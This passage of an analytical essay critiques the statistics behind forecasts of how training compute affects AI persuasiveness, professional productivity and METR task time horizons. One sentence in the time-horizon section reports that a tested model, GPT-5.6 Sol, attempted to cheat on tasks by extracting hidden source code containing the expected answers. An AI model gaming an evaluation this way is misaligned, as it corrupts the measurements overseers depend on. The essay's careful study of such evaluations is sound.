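The case for post-training is also uneven. The reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, helped open models far more than models that their developers had already post-trained. It gave the second group 0.63 points, well below the average gain of 1.59 points from ten times the compute. It also uses extra inference compute, because the system writes at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sends only the best one. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), the version published in *Science*, reports headline gains of "as much as" 51% for post-training and 27% for prompting. Each figure is the best result from several methods, so comparing it with the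 average gain from compute favours the methods.

The gain from prompting may not carry over to other models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same information prompt on newer models and found that it helped Claude and Grok but hurt GPT. In their first experiment it lowered GPT-4.1's effect by 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were under 1 point and well within the noise. (Their points are percentages of people who support a policy, so they don't convert directly into the units above.)

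How much a model can write also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models moved opinion by about 13.9 points. Limiting a model to human message lengths and typing speeds cut its effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), which is more than the gain the conversation study predicts from 100 times the compute.

Any such ranking depends on how much each influence is changed, and a tenfold increase in compute is an arbitrary step. Across all the models in the conversation study, which span nearly five tenfold increases, the line rises by 7.6 points, more than any gain in the table. Compute looks small at the frontier because the next tenfold increase is so expensive. At the fivefold yearly growth given in the first section, compute would add about 1.1 points a year, so the information prompt, where it works, is worth about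 two years of growth in training compute.

All these gains were measured right after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. No experiment has tested whether a gain from compute fades by the same proportion, but if it did, 1.59 points would shrink to about 0.2.

### Projecting beyond the largest models

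Hackenburg and colleagues use the slope for all models to project that a model with 10 times the compute of the current frontier would gain 1.59 points, and one with 100 times the compute would gain 3.19 points. Applying the slope's interval gives a range of 1.1 to 2.1 points at 10 times the compute and 2.1 to 4.3 points at 100 times.

Those ranges describe the average gain when post-training stays the same, not the gain of any particular model. The two versions of GPT-4o differ by more than twice the expected gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so a larger successor could easily persuade less. The range also depends on which slope is used. Frontier models are post-trained by their developers, and the slope for developer post-trained models gives a range of −2.4 to 3.7 points for 100 times the compute. That slope is confounded, but the cleaner one comes from chat-tuned models trained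 with at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of the estimate for Grok-3.

The intervals also depend on the assumption that the trend is a straight line. The team compared the line with a flexible curve and kept the line because the curve did not predict left-out models significantly better. With so few models, that is weak evidence against a bend. If the slope halved just beyond the frontier, 100 times the compute would add 1.6 points, which is below the projected range.

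The earlier message study shows how much this can matter. There too, the team found no significant bend when it added squared and cubed terms to the line. It then compared five curves, and a log-logistic curve, which levels off, fitted best. Hackenburg and colleagues extended it from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters and got a gain of 1.25 points. A power law gave perhaps as much as 5. The original slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters implies 5.8, with an interval of 3.0 to 8.6, which excludes the forecast of the best-fitting curve altogether. (The comparison is rough, because the team fitted the five curves with a different method.)

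The evidence for the log-logistic curve was modest. Its average error in predicting a left-out model was 1.40 points, compared with 1.47 for the straight line. It beat the straight line by 9 points on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, but by only 1.5 on BIC, which penalises them more heavily. Despite this small difference in fit, one curve forecasts about 1 point and the other nearly 6.

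## Professional productivity and an imprecise compute effect

Experiments with paid professionals are much smaller than the persuasion studies, so their estimates are less precise. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two preregistered trials that randomly assigned which AI model each worker could use. The first found a clear effect of training compute on translators' speed and earnings. The second is known for projecting that AI could raise US productivity by 20% in a decade, but its estimate of the compute effect is compatible with a sizeable benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

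### The translation trial

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI, to test their skill, and then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, without AI. They earned $10 for the full set, plus $2 for each translation that three experts graded at least 6 out of 7 on average. The registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), lists productivity against log compute as the main analysis.

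Access to any model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds. Among translators with a model, a tenfold increase in training compute raised earnings per minute by $0.19, or 16% of the $1.18 average. Merali gives a p-value of 0.001 for this slope, which implies, by the method in the first section, a standard error of $0.058 and a 95% interval of $0.08 to $0.31. However, the regression table lists a standard error of $0.0755, which implies a p-value of 0.01 and an interval of $0.04 to $0.34. Both intervals exclude zero, but the one from the table includes smaller effects.

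Ten times the compute also cut working time by 12.3% (interval 5% to 20%) and raised grades by 0.25 points on the 7-point scale (0.19 to 0.31). All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,392 translations were independent, although each translator did five and everyone shared the same 13 models.

Weaker translators, meaning those slower than the median on the first text, saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved 4.9% (p = 0.017 for the difference). The claim that weaker translators gained four times as much is less certain than the existence of a difference, because the faster group's gain is not distinguishable from zero and the ratio could therefore be almost anything above 1.

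### Three results from the second trial

The second trial, published in December 2025, used longer and more varied work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as analysing a website test, planning a response to a public relations crisis or choosing a steel supplier. Each had one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. A task paid $15, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 doubled that. Merali (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, summarises the results, three of which are easy to confuse:

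| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI against none | 81% higher base earnings per minute | 0.001 | 34% to 128% higher |
| One more year of model progress | 8% less time per task | 0.04 | 0.5% to 15% less |
| Ten times more training compute | 6% less time per task | 0.31 | 16% less to 6% more |

Only the first two effects were detected, and neither is the effect of compute alone. The first is the effect of access to AI, and the second is the combined effect of everything that changes between older and newer models.

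The 81% also needs care because it compares $1.24 a minute with $0.69, which is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, not the control group's average earnings. The constant is apparently the predicted earnings for one reference task. The unadjusted averages are $0.98 a minute without AI and $1.47 with it, a gain of 50%.

Even 50% looks odd given that workers with AI took only 6% less time on average (1,499 seconds against 1,600, p = 0.42). The two figures differ because very fast workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. Someone who finishes a $15 task in 5 minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes 40 minutes earns $0.38. A few people who submit the model's answer almost immediately can therefore raise average earnings per minute a lot while barely changing the average time.

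The yearly trend has a different problem, which is that the regression on release date must include the control group, whose workers had no model and therefore no release date. That regression covers 470 tasks, while the regression on compute, which Merali restricted to AI users, covers 316. The standard errors in the comparison of AI with no AI imply that the trial had about 320 tasks with AI and 160 without. The fitted earnings for November 2022, the starting point of the time scale, are $0.94 a minute, close to the control group's $0.98, so the control group seems to have been assigned that date. If so, part of the 8% a year is the one-off gain from having any AI at all.

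### The missing interval for compute

The headline compute result was reported without a confidence interval. The estimated slope is −0.0608 in the natural log of task time for each tenfold increase in compute. Its p-value of 0.31 implies a z-score of about 1.02 and a standard error near 0.060, close to the 0.0593 listed in the appendix. The 95% interval for the slope is −0.177 to 0.055, which means that the effect of ten times the compute could range from a 16% decrease in task time to a 6% increase.

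A study this size had little chance of giving a clear answer. With that standard error, it would have 80% power only if ten times the compute cut task time by about 15%. If the true saving is 6%, the power is about 18%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 2,400 tasks from AI users instead of 316. A May 2025 registry entry that matches the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), lists log productivity against log compute as the main analysis but leaves the minimum detectable effect field blank. At that stage, the plan was for 250 people and 16 models.

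None of this suggests that compute has no effect. Merali calls the two trials' results strikingly similar, and the time savings are closer than the quoted figures of 12.3% and 5.9% imply. The 12.3% for translation is the saving in seconds divided by the average time, while the 5.9% for consulting comes from a regression on log time. On the log scale, the translation saving is 8.9%, and the difference between the two trials is well within chance (p = 0.64). Pooling the two slopes, weighted by their precision, gives a saving of about 8% per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval of 2% to 14%. This estimate assumes that compute affects translation and consulting alike, and most of the weight comes from the translation trial.

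Dividing the second trial into smaller groups makes the estimates noisier still. For each tenfold increase in model compute, consultants were 6% slower, while analysts and managers were each about 9% faster, but none of the three slopes is distinguishable from zero. The trial also provides little evidence that gains differed between self-contained tasks and "agentic" ones, which required work with outside documents or software. Its abstract emphasizes this split more than the one by occupation and describes the gains on self-contained tasks as significantly larger. Task time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on self-contained tasks and by 4.8% on agentic tasks, but the difference between the two trends has a p-value of about 0.42. With Merali's full set of controls, the trends are nearly equal, at 10.5% and 9.6%.

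### How much of the progress came from compute

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The calculation has three steps:

1. The date regression gives a total fall in log time of 0.083 a year.
2. Training compute grew about 6.2-fold a year, or 0.79 tenfolds. Multiplying by the compute slope of 0.0608 gives 0.048 a year.
3. Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which counts as algorithmic progress.

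Dividing 0.048 by 0.083 gives 58%, a figure that also appears in the full write-up. The gap between 56% and 58% is tiny compared with the sampling error. With the yearly total held at 0.083, varying the compute slope across its 95% interval moves compute's share from about −53% to 169%. The data can't rule out the low end, where extra compute slowed people down and better algorithms more than made up for it, or the high end, where algorithms made models less useful.

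The total yearly improvement is also uncertain. At the lower bound of its interval, it is only 0.005, and the estimated contribution of compute would be nine times that.

A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would not separate the effect of compute from that of release date, which was also a problem with the capability index. None of the appendix's 30 tables reports a regression that includes both, so the subtraction probably counts some of the benefit of better algorithms as a benefit of compute.

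If every new model had used exactly 6.2 times the compute of the model released a year earlier, the compute slope would be 0.083/0.79, or 0.105 per tenfold increase in compute. The three steps would then attribute 100% of progress to compute, even if algorithms had produced all of it. The 44% attributed to algorithms therefore depends partly on how closely compute tracked release date among the 13 models.

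Adding the release date to the regression would reduce this bias but make the estimated compute slope less precise. If date and log compute had a correlation of 0.7 across the tasks, its standard error would rise by about 40%. A better design would choose models with different amounts of compute but similar release dates, such as small and large models of the same generation.

### Better model output, but no detectable gain in assisted work

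On the self-contained tasks, graders also marked answers that the models produced alone. The grades for these answers rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute (interval 0.21 to 0.82). The best models averaged above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI.

People who worked with a model received an average grade of about 4.3, with no detectable trend as compute increased. They improved on the weakest models' own answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Merali suggests that users can improve only output that is slightly better than their own, and that they lower the quality of anything better towards their own level, but adds that the experiment was not designed to find the mechanism.

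The claim that assisted quality "does not scale at all" is stronger than the data support. The slope is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval of −0.33 to 0.27. That range includes the 0.25 points that the translators gained with AI help, though the tasks and graders differed. The trial does provide evidence that unaided output improves more with compute than assisted work does, by 0.54 points per tenfold increase (p ≈ 0.01). This difference should be treated with caution because the unaided slope comes from 109 answers by only 11 models.

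Other experiments have also found that people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on work with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The losses varied widely between studies and tended to be smaller when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These results make Merali's finding about the strongest models more believable, but they don't establish how the quality of assisted work changes with compute.

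A forecaster can use the slope of 0.51 for a firm that plans to use the model's answer as it stands. If the firm expects its staff to rewrite the answer, the forecaster should use the assisted slope, which could mean anything from a modest loss to a modest gain.

### The projection of 20% productivity growth

The projection uses a framework that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which approximates the gain to the whole economy by multiplying the gain on the affected tasks by their share of costs. Merali's version is

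19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 175.1% productivity gain × 57% labour share of costs = 19.9%.

The first and last inputs come from Acemoglu. The middle one starts from the 81.3% gain in earnings per minute and adds five years of progress, with tasks taking 8% less time each year. After five years a task takes 0.92⁵, or 66%, of its present time. Dividing 1.813 by 0.66 gives about 2.75, a gain of 175%. We use five years, the midpoint of the decade, to approximate the decade's average.

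| Inputs | Gain on exposed tasks | Projected productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, with AI profitable on 23% of exposed tasks | 27% | 0.7% |
| AI profitable on all exposed tasks | 27% | 3.1% |
| Gain from AI access in the second trial | 81.3% | 9.2% |
| Five more years of the 8% yearly trend | 175.1% | 19.9% |

More than half of the final figure comes from the last row, which extends the yearly trend. The calculation doesn't use the compute slope, so the slope's p-value of 0.31 doesn't directly undermine the projection. Varying the yearly trend across its interval gives a final figure between 10% and 35%. Extending the trend also assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at the rates of the sample period. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth would need the compute slope. If compute growth at the sample rate were the only source of further progress, the same arithmetic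 would give 15%, with a range of 5% to 30%.

Using the unadjusted starting gain of 50% instead of 81% also lowers the projection, to 14%. A larger correction is needed because Acemoglu's 27% is a saving in labour costs, which can't exceed 100%. Work done 2.75 times as fast needs 64% less labour, and entering 64% instead of 175% lowers the projection to about 7%. Speed gains and labour savings are nearly equal for small improvements, for which Hulten's theorem works best, but they differ greatly here.

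An earlier projection of 6.9%, based on the translation trial, did rest on compute. Merali assumed that models trained with about 10³⁰ FLOP would be available by 2030 and used the translation results to scale up the gains found in older studies. The models in the trial spanned just over two orders of magnitude of training compute, up to around 10²⁵ FLOP, so the projection extends a straight line about five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

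Merali lists several caveats about the second trial. The tasks took 30 minutes on average, so the results may not carry over to projects that last days. Participants came from the recruitment site Prolific and may differ from leading professionals, despite a screening survey that rejected about 90% of applicants. They used the models through a text chat without tools or code execution, which probably understates what AI could do on the agentic tasks. The compute figures cover only training, not extra reasoning at inference. The macroeconomic calculation holds the mix of tasks in the economy fixed and ignores any speed-up in research, which Merali considers a reason the true gain could be larger. Two follow-ups are under way. One is a standing panel of professionals who will repeat standard tasks whenever a major model comes out, and the other is a set of trials on research work that takes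 several days.

### Model upgrades in everyday programming

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested whether better models improved people's output on work they had chosen themselves. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the GitHub activity of 297 of these users with that of 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

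That share had little room to rise, because about 94% of changes were already accepted before the upgrades, nearly always by the programmer who had proposed them. The number of accepted changes per week has no such limit. Both groups proposed fewer changes in the week after a release, but programmers who upgraded had 2.4% more changes accepted relative to those who didn't, with an interval of −4.9% to 10.2%. These results are compatible with Merali's 8% a year, although Hua contrasts the two. New Opus models came out roughly every two months in the period studied, and two months of progress at Merali's rate would raise output by about 1.4%, which is well inside that interval.

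## Task time horizons and a slowdown in compute

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can finish by itself, and calls this the agent's time horizon. Time horizons on software tasks have grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. If the growth in horizons depends on the growth in compute, slower compute growth could delay milestones such as month-long tasks by years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

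*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon measures human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

METR's current suite for this purpose, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 software tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve for each agent:

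ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − k·log₂t

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, a reflects the agent's ability, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/k). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/k). With k = 0.6 that factor is about 5, so an agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

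### Horizons and doubling times in 2026

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
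| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite has few tasks that this model fails. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that guess looked much too low.

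The doubling time is the time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double:

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR rounds the first row to seven months. The recent trend is faster on the new suite partly because the suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR gives no interval for the last row, which is based on the fewest models.

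Horizons are less certain than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged but changes the date of a milestone. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move that date by about eight months at a seven-month doubling time.

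When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts at cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that called for judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

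### From compute growth to horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that links the two trends. In the model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. All growth rates are yearly changes in natural logs.

1. The horizon depends on effective compute, Y = F(AC). If F is a power law with exponent γ, the horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C.
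2. Experiments improve algorithms, according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.
3. Dividing by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms must grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.
4. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

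growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)·g.

The factors multiplying g are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which gives a multiplier of 0.89. This is close to what happened at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, when its research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

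If compute's growth rate g halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 6-fold instead of 35-fold. Halving a growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, so compute that had grown 3.3-fold a year would grow 1.8-fold.

The change would be gradual, because algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate. Near the steady state, the half-life of this adjustment is ln 2/(λg). With λ = 1 and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the half-life is 7 months, and halving g doubles it to 14. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay in their forecasts.

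### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The model requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method hardly varies. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. They then ran a regression with one slope for all 30 data points and a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark.

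The shared-slope R² was 0.906, so compute accounted for about 91% of the variation left after allowing for the different starting levels. Horizons levelled off somewhat at the highest compute, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. That raised R² to 0.949 and gave the slope of 0.454, or a horizon 2.8 times as long for ten times the compute. Any error in the Chinchilla parameters carries over into this adjustment.

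A high R² shows that the points lie close to the line, not how precisely the study has measured the slope. If every log horizon in the data were twice as large, the slope would double to 0.908, and ten times the compute would make horizons 8 times as long. R² would still be 0.949. An interval for the slope needs a standard error:

standard error = slope × √((1 − R²)/(R² × degrees of freedom))

Thirty independent points would leave about 20 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval of 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold for the gain from ten times the compute. But the points are not independent, because the same few models appear on several benchmarks. With 5 degrees of freedom, the interval is 2.2-fold to 3.8-fold. Neither interval accounts for differences between these two model families and today's frontier models.

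Whitfill and colleagues did allow for repeated models when they used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress. They estimated 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The upper limit is so high because the calculation divides by the slope, as in the capability-index estimates.

The slope may also depend on the length of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models probably have horizons in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, since GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. A slope measured on these models could be too steep for longer tasks.

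In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let the slope change with scale by replacing log compute with (C^ρ − 1)/ρ, which makes the slope proportional to C^ρ. The fitted ρ was negative, so the slope falls as compute grows. Adding this one parameter raised R² to 0.972 and cut the variation left unexplained by the straight line by nearly half. They consider the evidence for this levelling off weak, but including it raises the forecast delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

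### Forecasts for month-long tasks

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The past trend implies that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The forecast delays this to 2033, and it delays 80% reliability on such tasks by seven years.

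The delay is longer for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon because more of its doublings come after the slowdown. If compute growth halves, each doubling after the slowdown takes seven extra months. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is 2.3 doublings behind, which adds about 16 months to its delay. The published delays of four and seven years differ by three years, so the projected slowdown must be sharper than a halving.

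Measurements from 2026 have changed the starting point. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 at its release in February 2026. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in spring 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would delay this milestone little. Even if each doubling took 14 months from the start, models would reach it in mid-2030. With the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, that last date ranges from late 2027 to late 2031.

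These dates apply to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter. Naam's extrapolation from capability-index scores puts the frontier at 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026, while data from inside OpenAI and Google imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but for matched models the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take nearly three years if horizons double every seven months and nearly six if they double every 14 months.

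### Why two steady trends do not show a cause

Whitfill and colleagues call the link between compute and horizon growth causal, but that claim rests on their equations. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates form a straight line on a log-log plot, whether or not one affects the other. For example, OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by that of staff gives an "elasticity" of about 2.5, and by the same reasoning, halving staff growth would halve horizon growth. The trend data can't show whether staff or compute drove horizon growth, because both rose steadily throughout.

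The comparison within model families is better evidence, since compute varies while methods stay nearly fixed. But it tests only the effect of training compute. The effect of experimental compute on algorithms remains an assumption, and with λ/β at 0.95, that effect accounts for almost half of the predicted growth. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to only about 9.4 months. The equation Y = F(AC) also leaves out methods whose benefit depends on scale (see the section on the capability index).

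A change in one trend without a matching change in the other would be more informative, and this may have happened since 2023. On METR's newer suite, the time horizon doubled every 197 days over the whole period, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Under the proportional rule, compute's growth rate would have had to rise by half, but Epoch AI's estimates of frontier training compute show no such increase.

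Reinforcement learning is a likely reason. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make this kind of training easier. A new training method could lift horizons for a few years without changing how they respond to compute in the long run, or it could have changed the ratio permanently. If the change is permanent, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 262, or less than nine months.

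### What a software-only acceleration would change

In a software-only acceleration, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make AI systems better researchers, and progress speeds up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this from their model by making experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress, so more capable AI researchers would not change the rate of discovery. They say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

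Another appendix adds human researchers, L, by replacing E^λ with (E^(1−α)·L^α)^λ. With α at about 0.67 and staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grow so much more slowly than compute, so it doesn't show that labour hardly matters.

Someone who expects a software-only acceleration would count AI systems as part of research labour, L. With the appendix's values, if compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth then halved, L would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to keep time horizons doubling every seven months. Companies couldn't hire people that fast, but they might be able to run more and better AI researchers.

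The feedback has to be stronger for progress to speed up without any growth in compute. Suppose research labour rises in proportion to A^φ, so that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds φ% to it. Progress then speeds up on its own if φαλ/β is greater than 1, which requires φ above about 1.6. Below that threshold, AI researchers amplify the effect of compute growth but don't replace it. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for the capability index follows the same logic.

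The two sides also disagree about how much researchers can make up for scarce compute. In the appendix's formula, extra labour can always substitute for some experiments. If testing a new idea requires a large training run, a thousand more AI researchers would mostly wait for chips, and the original model would be more accurate. If they could learn as much from small or better-chosen runs, α would be higher and the threshold easier to reach.

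Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research somewhat but not fully automating it. In its September observations, METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a one-off doubling of research speed would raise growth only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find. For the increase to last, the contribution of AI researchers would have to keep growing.

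### Five times the task length per tenfold of compute

An earlier forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The slope on the log-log plot was 0.694, so ten times the compute corresponded to tasks about five times as long. R² was 0.73, and release date predicted horizons better than compute did. When the fit included only four GPT models, the factor fell to 3.2.

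The post acknowledges that both factors include gains from better algorithms. Its example is Qwen2 72B, which used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates show how large this effect could be. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year while training compute grows fivefold, and every new model follows both trends exactly, a true factor of 2.8 would appear as 6.5. The post's factor of five lies between 2.8 and 6.5, much as the slope across all models did for the capability index.

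Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one would take about 44 times the compute if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by five, but about 330 times if it multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The 44-fold estimate is reasonable only for a forecaster who also expects algorithms to keep improving alongside compute at the old rate.

### Whether compute growth is slowing

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth was likely to slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. That pace would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030,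 but the added delays would push it back to around 2035.

If spending takes ten years instead of five to reach the same level, its average growth rate is halved. Compute growth would slow less than that, because each dollar also buys more calculation every year.

Data from 2026 do not yet show whether growth in training compute is slowing. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold per year on average since 2020, but a recent slowdown would barely change that average. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, although another year of growth at that rate would have produced one five times as large. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so the absence of a larger known run is weak evidence of a slowdown.

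Training compute can also keep growing quickly for a while after growth in total compute slows. Epoch AI expected that developers could sustain fivefold annual growth for another year or two by moving chips from other work to training. This would violate Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that training and experimental compute grow together. If training starts as a tenth of research compute and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 3.3-fold, their equations give horizon growth about 16% faster than the proportional rule does. The extra growth ends once developers can't move any more compute from experiments to training.

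A forecaster who wants to test the 2033 date should therefore track total research compute rather than the largest training run. Even that evidence would not be conclusive in 2026, because OpenAI's projected spending stays close to the old trend until about 2028.

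## Forecasting when the evidence shows only that compute helps

Whitfill and colleagues could project the effect of a compute slowdown because they had estimated how much compute lengthens time horizons. Many forecasters have no such estimate for the outcome they care about. They know that more compute helps, but they have to find the size of the effect somewhere else. They usually do it in one of four ways, or in a mixture of them:

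| Way of supplying the size | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extend past capability over time and leave compute implicit | Compute, methods and spending patterns keep changing as before | One of them changes pace |
| Borrow a slope from another measure | Both measures respond to compute in the same way | The other measure or kind of compute behaves differently |
| Read a slope off a published chart | The axes are legible and only compute varies along the curve | The axis lacks numbers, or the training recipe changed between points |
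| State a prior distribution | The forecaster's judgement covers the true value | The distribution is too narrow or centred in the wrong place |

### Borrowed slopes

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to estimate the gain from a different kind of training. Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to one model family's benchmark scores against pretraining compute. It then estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition.

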